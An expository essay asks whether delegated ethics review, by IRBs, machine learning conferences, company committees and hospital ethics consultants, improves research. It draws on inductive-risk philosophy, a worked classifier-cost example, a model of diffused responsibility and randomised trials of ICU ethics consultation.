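# Does Delegated Ethics Review Improve Machine Learning Research?

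## How ethics review works and how its effects can be measured

In delegated ethics review, people who did not plan a research project and are not doing its technical work judge whether it is ethically acceptable. They may sit on a university committee, review papers for a conference, advise doctors in a hospital or work in another department of the company doing the research.

In the United States, ethics review became a legal requirement after scandals in medicine. The physician Henry Beecher exposed a series of abusive studies in 1966. In 1972 the journalist Jean Heller reported that the Public Health Service had left men with syphilis untreated for 40 years in its Tuskegee study. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required review boards for research on human subjects. Hospitals followed without a federal mandate. According to the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Clinical Ethics Consultation*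 (2016), 1 percent of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, while a 2007 survey found that every hospital with more than 400 beds had a formal way to get ethics advice. Machine learning conferences adopted ethics review only this decade.

Supporters expect an outsider to notice what an invested researcher overlooks. Critics worry about diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less about a problem when others share responsibility for it. Researchers may leave ethics to the reviewers, and the reviewers may assume the researchers have told them everything that matters. There is no known randomised trial in machine learning that could settle the question, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals and human-subjects research. How well this evidence applies to machine learning depends on how the institutions differ.

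### One project and where review could meet it

In an invented example, a university group and a company want a model that recognises people and their expressions. They copy two million photographs of faces from public web pages without asking the people in them, train the model, and write a paper for a machine learning conference. The company then puts the photographs and the model online for anyone to download.

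An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts, could review the project before the team collects any photographs. A company review committee could review it then, just before release, or both times. The conference would review it after the team has collected the photographs and built a working model. Hospital ethicists would not review the research. They might become involved a year later if a ward used the model to score pain in a patient who cannot speak and the family distrusted the score, and they would consider that patient's treatment.

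The project could also go ahead without any reviewer objecting. The IRB may find that federal rules exempt research on public photographs, and the conference's reviewers may focus on the paper's accuracy figures and raise no concern.

### Institutional review boards

Many countries call the IRB a research ethics committee. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule sets its procedure. The details here come from the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a copy published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The same sections were still in the government's online code, eCFR's *Title 45* (2026), in June 2026.

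The researcher first writes a protocol describing what will happen to the subjects, what could go wrong and how the subjects will give consent. A board of at least five members then reviews it. One member must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and one must have no other tie to the institution. A majority of the members meets and votes. For low-risk studies, the chair or one experienced member may approve alone, but only the full board can refuse. To approve a study, the members must find that it exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk, that the remaining risk is reasonable given the expected benefit, and that the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate. Otherwise they can require changes or refuse the study, and the researcher can reply to a refusal.

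Researchers may not start covered research until the IRB approves it. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot authorize one that it has refused. The board can also suspend a study if the researchers break its terms or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm. The scope of its review is narrow, however, because the Common Rule excludes the long-range effects of applying the results. In the face project, members could ask how the team stores the photographs but would have to ignore what a police force might do with the model.

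### Conferences

Conferences review ethics after a study is finished, when researchers submit it for publication. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) described three arrangements in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a report for the Computing Research Association. Ordinary reviewers can judge ethics along with everything else, senior chairs can do it, or a separate committee can review the papers that ordinary reviewers send to it. They recommended the separate committee, which NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest meetings in the field, already uses.

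At machine learning conferences, the process starts when a technical reviewer puts an ethics flag on a submitted paper, which sends it to ethics review. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) lists eight kinds of major concern that a reviewer can tick, including privacy and consent, discrimination, and surveillance. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), also includes a question about what expertise the ethics reviewer should have.

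The conference recruits ethics reviewers to judge the ethics of flagged papers. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) asked each of them to take up to five papers and to treat a flag as a claim that might be wrong. They test the claim, look for concerns the flag missed, and consider whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. Their comments go to the technical reviewers, the area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the paper's review), and the authors, who may reply. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the whole process, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Cranor's group also describes conditional acceptance, which takes effect only once the authors make required changes.

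A reviewer would find much to flag in the face paper. Under the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS adopted in 2023, people who build a dataset of real people should obtain explicit consent or explain why they could not. They should also protect biometric data more strongly and put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. But the photographs and the model would still exist after a rejection. The authors could post the paper on a preprint archive, where oversight is weaker, as Cranor and colleagues point out, and the company could release the model without a paper.

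### Clinical ethics consultation

Clinical ethics consultation is advice from an ethicist or ethics committee on a disputed decision about a patient's care, requested by someone involved, often a doctor. In good practice, as the physicians Hannah Lipman and Tia Powell describe it in the AMA Journal of Ethics, the consultant works out the ethical question with the requester, reads the patient's record, visits the patient and speaks with the clinicians and family. The parties then meet to try to reach an agreement. The consultant may or may not make a recommendation. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice*, studied a German hospital service whose consultants could choose whether to give one.

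The advice is usually not binding. A fictional case in the same journal illustrates this. An emergency doctor has minutes to decide whether to put a breathing tube into an unconscious man who has taken an overdose and carries a do-not-resuscitate form. She phones the director of the hospital's ethics committee, who reasons that she may withhold the tube. She thinks it over, does not insert it, and the man dies. When his daughter arrives and objects, the doctor mentions the consultation, and the daughter accuses her of using a short phone call to justify doing nothing.

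A hospital consultation also starts with someone who already knows there is a problem. Conference review depends on a technical reviewer noticing a problem in someone else's work, and the IRB reviews every covered study whether or not anyone is worried. A good result for hospital consultation is therefore weak evidence that conference review would find the risks in the face dataset.

### Company review committees

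A company review committee assesses a firm's research or products for ethical risk before they go ahead. Each firm writes its own rules, so practice varies. Typically, a project team describes its plan on a form, and staff let routine projects proceed and send doubtful ones to the committee. The committee's members, mostly employees from research, legal and policy departments, can clear a project, attach conditions or refuse it. The executives who set up the committee can usually overrule its decisions.

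The committee has the advantage of seeing the face project at the idea stage and again before release, when it might usefully require the company to keep the photographs private and give the model only to users it has checked. But the company that wants the product also pays the members' salaries.

### Five outcomes

Review can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so the evidence needs sorting by outcome: detection, change, harm, cost and responsibility.

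Detection means finding real risks. Review can fail at this by missing a real ethical problem (a false negative) or by flagging a project for ethics review that turns out to have no ethical problem (a false positive). A raw count of flags includes both real problems and false positives, so measuring detection requires a separate judgment of which risks are real. Researchers can get one by planting the risk themselves. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, included mock protocols among its suggested measures. A board reviews an invented study with a known flaw to test whether it notices the flaw.

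Change means that the researchers alter the research, and the natural way to measure it is to compare versions of a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) compared flagged submissions to ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, with later versions, and separated changes in the technical work from changes in how authors described it. For the face project, adding a paragraph about privacy would change the description, while deleting the photographs of people who never agreed would change the work. Such comparisons can include revisions that authors made for reasons unrelated to the flag, and can miss problems that a team expecting review fixed before anyone outside saw a first version.

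Harm is the outcome that matters most and the one with the least direct evidence. The best test of whether review reduces harm would compare similar projects with and without review, ideally by random assignment. Counting injuries among reviewed projects is a poor substitute. Luke Gelinas, a senior IRB chair at the review company Advarra, argued at a government webinar that a careful board can approve a study in which someone is unlucky, and a careless board can approve one in which nothing happens to go wrong. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which share oversight of IRBs, summarise the webinar in *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). The problem is worse with the face dataset, since the victim might be a stranger whom a shop's camera misidentifies years later.

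Review can cause delays, add burden and stop some research from being done. Days from submission to decision are easy to count, but this measure can mislead. Rachel Lally of Penn State University told the same webinar that staff there had shortened their own turnaround time but then found that researchers were taking longer with theirs. Abandoned projects are harder to count, and projects that nobody proposed for fear of review leave no record. Not all of this lost work is a drawback, because review is meant to stop some projects.

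Responsibility here refers to whether the technical team still makes its own ethical judgments. Official guidance says it should. NeurIPS calls ethical research a shared responsibility and presents ethics reviewers as a resource for unsure colleagues, and the security conference USENIX tells authors that IRB approval does not absolve them of responsibility. These statements are evidence of what organisers want, but finding out what researchers do would require observing whether they raise problems unprompted, and whether they do so less often when they know a reviewer will look later.

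### Why most studies measure process

Most research on ethics review measures only one of these outcomes, cost. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, gathered 198 articles on research ethics review and found no agreed criteria for judging it. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that studies of staffing, review times and consistency cannot show effectiveness unless they also collect data on the welfare and rights of subjects. In 2024, Karen Giardiello of the FDA opened the webinar by saying that validated measures of human subject protection did not exist.

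Official assessments also look mainly at how committees are set up and run. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* sorts its indicators for committees into structure, resources, procedures, transparency and self-monitoring. These indicators are useful, because a committee without trained staff will probably review badly. But *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) argues that audits and accreditation, by focusing on structure and process, leave open whether participants are any safer. Opinion surveys do not settle this question either. In a 2021 survey by an accrediting body for IRB programmes, 73 percent of respondents thought that accreditation strengthened the protection of participants, but the respondents were 103 administrators of accredited programmes, out of 253 whom the survey reached.

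Part of the reason is that the review process is documented. The Common Rule requires institutions to keep minutes, votes and correspondence for at least three years, so anyone with access can count days and decisions. Injuries that review prevented leave no such record. *The Problem*, a statement from a University of Pennsylvania research group on ethics oversight, notes that the burdens of review are well studied while its benefits are not, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of seeing prevented harm.

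People also disagree about what review is for. The bioethicist Holly Taylor, who moderated the webinar, listed four aims for IRBs: protecting participants, promoting valuable research, building an ethical culture and earning public trust. A board could do well on some of these and badly on others. Hospital ethics consultation has the same problem. In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 48 studies. Of these, 31 reported on quality (including satisfaction with the service) and 19 on clinical factors. Few used validated measures. People in the field still disagree about whether consultants should mediate or recommend, which makes it hard to say what a good consultation should achieve.

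### Why missed risks are hard to count

Unlike most unflagged papers, flagged papers get a second reading and leave a record. Cranor and colleagues accept that ordinary reviewers will miss some papers that needed ethics review, but no conference has a list of the missed papers.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, reviewers flag 50, and ethics reviewers confirm a real problem in 30. The conference can work out from its records that 60 percent of the flags were right. The share of risky papers that review caught is 30 / (30 + *m*), where *m* is the number of risky papers among the 950 that nobody flagged. Review caught 75 percent of the risky papers if *m* is 10 and 10 percent if *m* is 270, but the conference's records would be the same either way.

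The remedy is to send a random sample of unflagged papers to ethics reviewers. A sample of 100 would contain about one risky paper in the first case and about 28 in the second, a large enough difference to tell a good system from a bad one. Volunteers would have to do 100 extra reviews, though, and would find no risks in most of the papers.

Even then, the auditors could see only what the authors had written. A computer security researcher interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said, "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically", but added that a reviewer can determine whether the write-up addresses the issues. If the face paper describes its photographs as "images from public sources", an auditor has no more information than the reviewer who let it pass. Lawsuits or journalists expose some of these risks later, but that depends on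 who happens to be looking.

Auditors also differ on what counts as a real problem. The NeurIPS guidelines tell ethics reviewers that a concern may depend on cultural context and may not hold worldwide. One auditor might count every scraped face as a missed risk and another only children's faces, so they would get very different values of *m* from the same 100 papers.

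## Arguments for and against separating value judgments from technical work

No conference knows how many risks its reviewers miss, so much of the dispute over ethics review has been about principle. Supporters treat ethical judgment as a separate job that outsiders can do better than the researchers. Opponents reply that it is part of making technical decisions that outsiders never see, many of them small and made early in a project.

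### The case for separation

Researchers have something to lose by finding a problem in their own work. If the student who collected the two million faces in the invented project concludes that the people in them should have consented, the student loses months of work and misses a deadline. An ethics reviewer loses nothing by reaching the same conclusion. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) makes a related argument for independent public inquiries. He recounts that the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and that a co-chair later said doing so would have destroyed it. Thompson thought the commission was too close to the political parties and recommended appointing experts and citizens instead. The commission was looking back at a disaster, whereas an ethics reviewer has to foresee one, but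 the pull of loyalty is similar. A company review committee is less independent in this way than a conference reviewer.

Another argument for separation is that an ethicist or privacy lawyer has seen many consent forms and knows how earlier projects went wrong. But *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) doubts that outside knowledge is enough when mathematicians leave ethics to their managers. A manager trained in the humanities may miss problems buried in the technical detail, and one trained in mathematics may not connect the work to society. The rare manager with both kinds of training lacks the time, since checking technical work is slow. Even marking an undergraduate's exercise can take longer than solving it. The primer concludes that mathematicians must at least begin the ethical thinking themselves. That seems right, but a second reader may still help.

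Separation should also make decisions more consistent. Two teams that scrape the same photographs might reach opposite views about consent, while a shared committee could hold both to one standard. This only works if the reviewers agree with each other, which researchers can measure.

Finally, outsiders can speak for people outside the laboratory. The Common Rule's requirement that a board include someone with no other tie to the institution serves this purpose. There is also a democratic argument for separation. In *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, Liam Kofi Bright attributes to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois the view that scientists should keep their moral and political values out of their reasoning, partly because the public would otherwise stop trusting them. On this view, a machine learning researcher has no special authority to decide which risks other people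 should bear.

### Inductive risk

The main philosophical objection starts from the fact that evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist may be wrong to accept or reject a hypothesis. Philosophers, following Carl Hempel, call the chance of such an error *inductive risk*. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this risk makes value judgments unavoidable, because scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey rejected this conclusion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), but he illustrated the reasoning with two factory tests. Suppose samples make it equally probable that a batch of ball bearings is sound and that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. An inspector might reasonably accept the bearings and reject the vaccine.

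Rudner argued against the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument from the decision to accept or reject a hypothesis to the steps before it, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

Toxicologists must choose a level of statistical significance. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cancers, so regulation ends up too weak. A lax level has the opposite effect. More rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Reading the slides also requires judgment. Pathologists examined the liver slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the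 last reading, in 1990, at which seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation as a result.

Researchers must also choose how to interpret the results. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of tumours. The dose might have been safe, but with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer.

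The laboratory could try to keep values out of the slide reading by hiding which rats had received dioxin. Douglas favours such blinding where it works, but it could not work fully in this study because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that the people who apply a finding should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas answered that many of the risks of error that scientists take are hidden from the public, so the people who apply the finding cannot weigh them. For example, a regulator who reads a tumour count cannot tell how many borderline slides went into it. Conference ethics reviewers are in much the same position, since they too receive the result after the researchers have made their choices.

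Still, a good deal of ethics review falls outside the argument. Douglas distinguishes the consequences of error from the direct consequences of an action, such as experimenting on people without their consent. An IRB can refuse a study for lack of consent without judging its significance level. The case for delegation looks much weaker for decisions about which errors to tolerate, and machine learning involves many of those.

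### Choosing a classifier's errors

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to pick out patients who need a cancer check. Of its 10,000 patients, 100 have cancer, and the developers compare three rules. *L* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed cancer.

| Rule | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
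|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100*L* |
| Strict threshold | 30 | 200 | 97.7% | 30*L* + 200 |
| Lenient threshold | 10 | 900 | 90.9% | 10*L* + 900 |

The most accurate rule calls everyone healthy, so it finds no cancers. Koray Karaca's *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (2021) warns of this problem when one category is rare. If the aim is instead to minimize total harm, counting a missed cancer as *L* times as bad as a false alarm, calling everyone healthy is best when *L* is below about 2.9, the strict threshold is best from there up to 35, and the lenient one is best above 35. The patient records cannot determine *L*, because it depends on how much a late diagnosis matters compared with a frightening and unnecessary test.

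Developers can also make this choice without noticing. According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), software packages often weigh the two errors equally unless someone changes the setting, and keeping the default is a value judgment. In this example, the default is *L* = 1, which favours the rule that finds no cancers.

Karaca gives the example of a bank that lends money. If the bank would rather take risks than lose good customers, its developers should penalize the model more for rejecting a reliable borrower than for accepting an unreliable one. A cautious bank would want the reverse. The developers use these penalties in training, so the same records produce different models for the two banks. An ethics reviewer could ask what penalties the developers used, but a paper that reports only accuracy gives the reviewer little reason to ask.

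Sometimes a value judgment helps determine how large an experiment must be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the required size for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. In its example, a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs at least 915 trials without a failure if the harm would appear once in 100 trials, and at least 92,097 if it would appear once in 10,000. The required number also rises the worse the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model, so a reviewer who considers that mistake worse than the developers do may ask for more tests after the team has spent its budget.

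A claim can also affect people without leading directly to a decision about anyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the scores were low. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could deprive people of useful policies, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable could encourage governments to rely on algorithms that don't work.

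Some philosophers go further and hold that values enter the algorithm itself. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free* argues that confining values to the data and the final decisions overlooks the design choices in between. Tom Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* finds parts of this argument too hasty. It discusses a 1989 program for recognising handwritten digits, whose designers built in what they knew about shapes to make the program more accurate. They also made choices for computational convenience, and Sterkenburg accepts that such practical judgments are inevitable. But convenience is not obviously an ethical matter. Karaca likewise thinks that comparing a model's predictions with the right answers involves no social values. So the objection to separating values from technical work is strongest for error costs, data and labels, and it gives little reason to involve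 an ethicist in every coding decision.

### Leaving the threshold to the user

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that the people who must act should weigh the consequences. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may reasonably make different choices given the same probability that the vaccine is safe, so a scientist who simply declared it safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly.

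This suits classifiers fairly well. Suppose the developers give the hospital a probability *p* that each patient has cancer. The expected loss is *pL* from sending the patient home and 1 − *p* from ordering a check, so the hospital should order the check when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 35 the threshold is about 2.8 percent, and with *L* = 1 it is 50 percent. A hospital committee can choose *L* without understanding how the developers trained the model, so the developers can delegate this part of the ethical judgment.

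Rudner had anticipated this argument, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even that hypothesis, but admitted that his own account had serious difficulties, including that physics textbooks list laws without attaching probabilities. In practice, the classifier's *p* depends on how pathologists labelled the training slides. If they counted every borderline case as healthy, *p* will be too low, and the hospital cannot correct for that by moving the threshold unless it knows how they labelled those cases.

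The philosopher Gregor Betz offered a more flexible defence in 2013. Scientists who cannot justify a precise probability can report a range or an order of magnitude, or weaken the claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can also state a result as conditional on a disputed assumption, an approach that Betz noted Douglas had favoured in a 2009 book. For example, the developers could publish two sets of results, one counting borderline tissue as healthy and one as cancer. Betz's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which asks its authors to state their uncertainty in this way.

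*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and so does not avoid value judgments. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments must make value judgments for practical reasons. Philosophers' support for the value-free ideal appears to have fallen since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

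Betz's advice is good practice whoever is right about the ideal, and it would give ethics reviewers much more to work with. But following it is demanding, because someone on the technical team has to notice that the borderline slides matter, think about who could suffer from the wrong choice, and write it down. *Making Intelligence* (2022) similarly recommends that people who build machine learning benchmarks discuss the ethical risks of their choices in the paper or its documentation. A team that has stopped thinking about ethics because reviewers will do it is unlikely to write such a passage.

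### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands*. Thompson argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone equally, distorts responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, alongside the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revisited the four barriers for machine learning.

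Ethics review can spread responsibility for harm across more people. If the face dataset passes conference review and a stalker later uses it to identify someone, the authors can point out that an ethics reviewer read the paper. The reviewer can reply that the paper mentioned only "images from public sources". The area chair can say they relied on the reviewer, and the company's lawyers can say they relied on the conference. Each excuse would be partly true, and without the review the authors would have had fewer people to point to.

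Thompson's remedy is to involve more people, provided that each has a precisely defined duty. An organisation should name particular people as overseers and give them independence and information, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if they fail. Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse, because competent officials should anticipate common kinds of failure. An ethics reviewer who knows that authors often describe scraped data vaguely should ask where the photographs came from. Thompson's evidence consists of three government failures and the inquiries into them, so it cannot show how often an overseer with a well-defined duty prevents harm. It does suggest that a conference should give its reviewers specific questions to answer and tell authors which questions remain theirs.

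### When review does more harm than good

A simple model shows how much less careful authors can become before review makes things worse. Let *a* be the probability that authors catch an ethical risk themselves, and *r* the probability that reviewers catch a risk the authors missed. Both miss a risk with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). If, for illustration, *a* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.3, the authors alone miss 40 percent of risks, and review cuts this to 28 percent.

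Now suppose that authors relax because they expect a reviewer to look, and their catch rate falls to *a*′. Review still helps as long as (1 − *a*′)(1 − *r*) is smaller than 1 − *a*, which means that

*a*′ > (*a* − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

With the same numbers, the break-even point is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

| Authors' catch rate with review | Risks that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (no loss of care) | 28% |
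| 0.50 | 35% |
| 0.43 | 40% (same as no review) |
| 0.30 | 49% |

The authors' care can therefore fall by more than a quarter before review does net harm. The margin is smaller for teams that start out careful. If *a* is 0.9, the break-even point is about 0.86, so a small lapse cancels the benefit. If *a* is only 0.2, review cannot do net harm even if the authors stop caring altogether, because the reviewers alone catch more than the authors used to. Conferences might therefore gain most from reviewing teams that give little thought to ethics, and should worry most about making conscientious teams less careful. Experiments on delegation could measure how far care falls.

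The model's main assumption is that authors and reviewers catch risks independently, so that reviewers are as likely to find a risk the authors missed as one they caught. This is doubtful, because a risk hidden in the technical detail is hard for everyone to find. Suppose reviewers would catch 30 percent of all risks but only 10 percent of those that authors normally miss. They must then catch about 43 percent of the risks that authors normally find. Even if authors remain as careful as before, 36 percent of risks now get past both groups, and the break-even point rises from 0.43 to about 0.53. The share of risks that authors catch can therefore fall by only 7 percentage points before review stops helping, compared with 17 under independence.

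The model also gives every risk equal weight and counts every risk caught as fixed. It leaves out the burden of false flags and the possibility that expecting review may make authors more careful. At a conference, *r* must also include the flagging step, because ethics reviewers see only the papers that technical reviewers flag. If technical reviewers flag 40 percent of the papers with a risk that the authors missed, and ethics reviewers recognise the problem in three-quarters of those, *r* is 0.3.

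A single value of *r* also hides large differences between kinds of risk. Reviewers have a fair chance of noticing that a paper uses photographs of strangers, but *r* might be 0.05 for an error weight that the developers left at its default and never mentioned. Review would then do net harm if the authors' catch rate fell from 0.60 to below about 0.58.

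## Randomised trials of ethics consultation in hospitals

Researchers have tested hospital ethics consultation more rigorously than any other form of delegated ethical advice, because in a few studies they chose at random which cases went to a consultant. Staff tend to call consultants to their hardest cases, where patients are more likely to die whatever anyone advises, so simply comparing cases with and without a consultant could make good advice look harmful. When cases are assigned at random, the two groups should differ only by chance and by the advice.

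Few randomised trials of ethics consultation in hospitals exist. Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, searched for them on behalf of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They screened 9,070 records and found four trials, published between 2000 and 2014, with a total of 1,165 patients. All four took place in intensive care units (ICUs), three in the United States and one in Taiwan.

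### Two trials of disputed treatment

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led the first two trials. Some patients spend their last days on a ventilator because doctors and relatives can't agree whether to stop, and an ethics consultant might shorten that time by settling the dispute sooner. Schneiderman's team therefore counted the days of treatment given to patients who died in hospital, and called this *nonbeneficial treatment*.

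The first trial, published in 2000, enrolled 74 patients at one centre. Nurses identified patients whose care raised a conflict over values, and a member of the ethics committee advised on about half of them. Schildmann and colleagues compare 70 of these patients, 35 in each group. In each group, 21 patients died. Among those who died, the consultation group had spent nine fewer days in the ICU. With only 42 deaths, the confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 17 fewer days.

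The second trial, published in 2003, was much larger, with 551 patients in seven US hospitals. Nurses looked for disputes, such as staff and family disagreeing about aggressive treatment or relatives disagreeing about who should decide. A computer then assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the trial, the consultant explained the dispute in plain ethical terms, considered what the patient wanted or would have wanted, and then helped the parties carry out an agreement or work through their disagreement.

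Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* reports that, among patients who died, those in the consultation group had spent fewer days on average in hospital (8.7 against 11.6 with usual care), in the ICU (6.4 against 7.9) and on a ventilator (6.5 against 8.2). The groups did not differ significantly in artificial feeding or death rate.

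Many patients did not get what the computer had assigned. Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group had a consultation, and 77 of the 273 in usual care also had one, because any member of staff could still request it. The researchers analysed all patients in their assigned groups, which is the right way to protect the randomisation. But the trial therefore tested the effect of raising the consultation rate from 28 to 76 percent, and a larger difference in rates might have shown a larger effect.

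The evidence for fewer ICU days is weaker than the trial's reported p-value of 0.03 suggests. Schildmann's group calculated a confidence interval from the published figures, and it ran from 3.4 fewer days to half a day more. The reduction in hospital days remained statistically significant, but only narrowly.

The agency also reports that 87 percent of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives interviewed found the consultations helpful. This figure has no comparison because the usual-care group could not be asked the same question. More than a quarter of both staff and families found the process stressful. Among families, 72 percent agreed with the decision reached, compared with 81 percent of staff.

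In 2005, Todd Gilmer, Schneiderman and colleagues estimated how much the consultations had saved, using data from about 500 patients at six hospitals. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients* puts the average hospital cost of a patient who died at $24,938 in the consultation group and $30,184 in usual care. Among survivors, neither cost nor length of stay differed between the groups. The team projected a saving of $157,380 for a hospital with 40 ICU beds, which is 30 times the average saving per death. A hospital would probably save much less, because most ICU costs are fixed, as *Futile Care in the ICU* points out, so emptying a bed early saves little.

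### Advice before anyone disagrees

Schneiderman then helped test whether an ethicist could do more good by getting involved earlier. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, ran a trial at a San Francisco hospital from October 2007 to February 2010. The trial enrolled 384 patients who had spent at least five days in the ICU, whether or not anyone had noticed an ethical problem. For 174 patients, an ethicist met the patient and family, asked about their values, looked for open or hidden conflicts, and followed the case until discharge. The other 210 received usual care.

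The ethicist made no measurable difference. Patients who died had spent 23 days in hospital with the ethicist and 21 without, and 11 days in the ICU in both groups. Costs were about $167,000 with the ethicist and $165,000 without. In the ethicist group, 75 percent of patients and families and 86 percent of staff rated the care highly, compared with 84 and 81 percent in usual care. Neither difference in ratings was statistically significant. Schildmann and colleagues raise the possibility that a hospital-run service favours satisfying its staff.

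They also suggest why this trial found no benefit when Schneiderman's earlier ones had. In the earlier trials, the consultant came in after a nurse had spotted a conflict, whereas here the visit was automatic. That is plausible, but the San Francisco trial also took place in a single hospital several years later, and with only 108 deaths it could have missed a modest benefit. If the explanation is right, ethical advice helps most where people already know they disagree. Ethics review of unflagged machine learning papers might then do little to improve them, although it would still be the way to count the risks that flagging misses.

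### A trial that measured agreement

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, thought that agreement about the goal of a patient's care was a better measure than most, since reaching it is part of a consultant's job. They randomised 62 patients in three surgical ICUs at a Taiwanese university hospital, each only after a doctor or nurse had asked for a consultation. Staff reported an agreed goal for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group (85 percent) and 7 of the 29 in usual care (24 percent).

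This is by far the most impressive result in any of the trials, but the researchers defined agreement differently in the two groups. With a consultant, a case counted as agreement if someone followed one of the consultant's suggestions. In usual care, the family and the staff had to agree on an option. A doctor could follow a consultant's suggestion while the family still objected, and the case would count as agreement. The researchers also asked only the staff, who knew which patients had a consultant.

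The trial also measured length of stay for all patients, not only those who died. After the dispute began, patients stayed in hospital for a median of 7 days in the consultation group and 21 days in the usual-care group. The median total stays were 25 and 70 days. Most of the difference in total stay seems to have arisen before the dispute, when no consultant was involved, so the groups probably differed by chance from the start. Three-quarters of the patients died, so a shorter stay often meant an earlier death.

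### What the reviews make of them

| Trial | When the consultant came in | Deaths, consultation group | Deaths, usual care | ICU days with consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | A nurse saw a conflict | 21 of 35 (60%) | 21 of 35 (60%) | 9 fewer, among patients who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | A nurse saw a conflict | 173 of 276 (63%) | 156 of 270 (58%) | 1.4 fewer, among patients who died |
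| Andereck and colleagues | After five days in the ICU | 56 of 174 (32%) | 52 of 210 (25%) | No difference, among patients who died |
| Chen and colleagues | A doctor or nurse asked | 26 of 33 (79%) | 21 of 29 (72%) | 13 fewer, among all patients |

Schildmann and colleagues concluded that these trials do not establish whether consultation works. They rated the certainty of the evidence "very low" for every outcome they had chosen in advance and could assess. Only the report of the 2003 trial explained how the random sequence was produced, and the two largest trials enrolled too few patients to meet their own aims. The trials used 41 different outcome measures in total, but no trial reported on moral distress, quality of life or patients' involvement in decisions.

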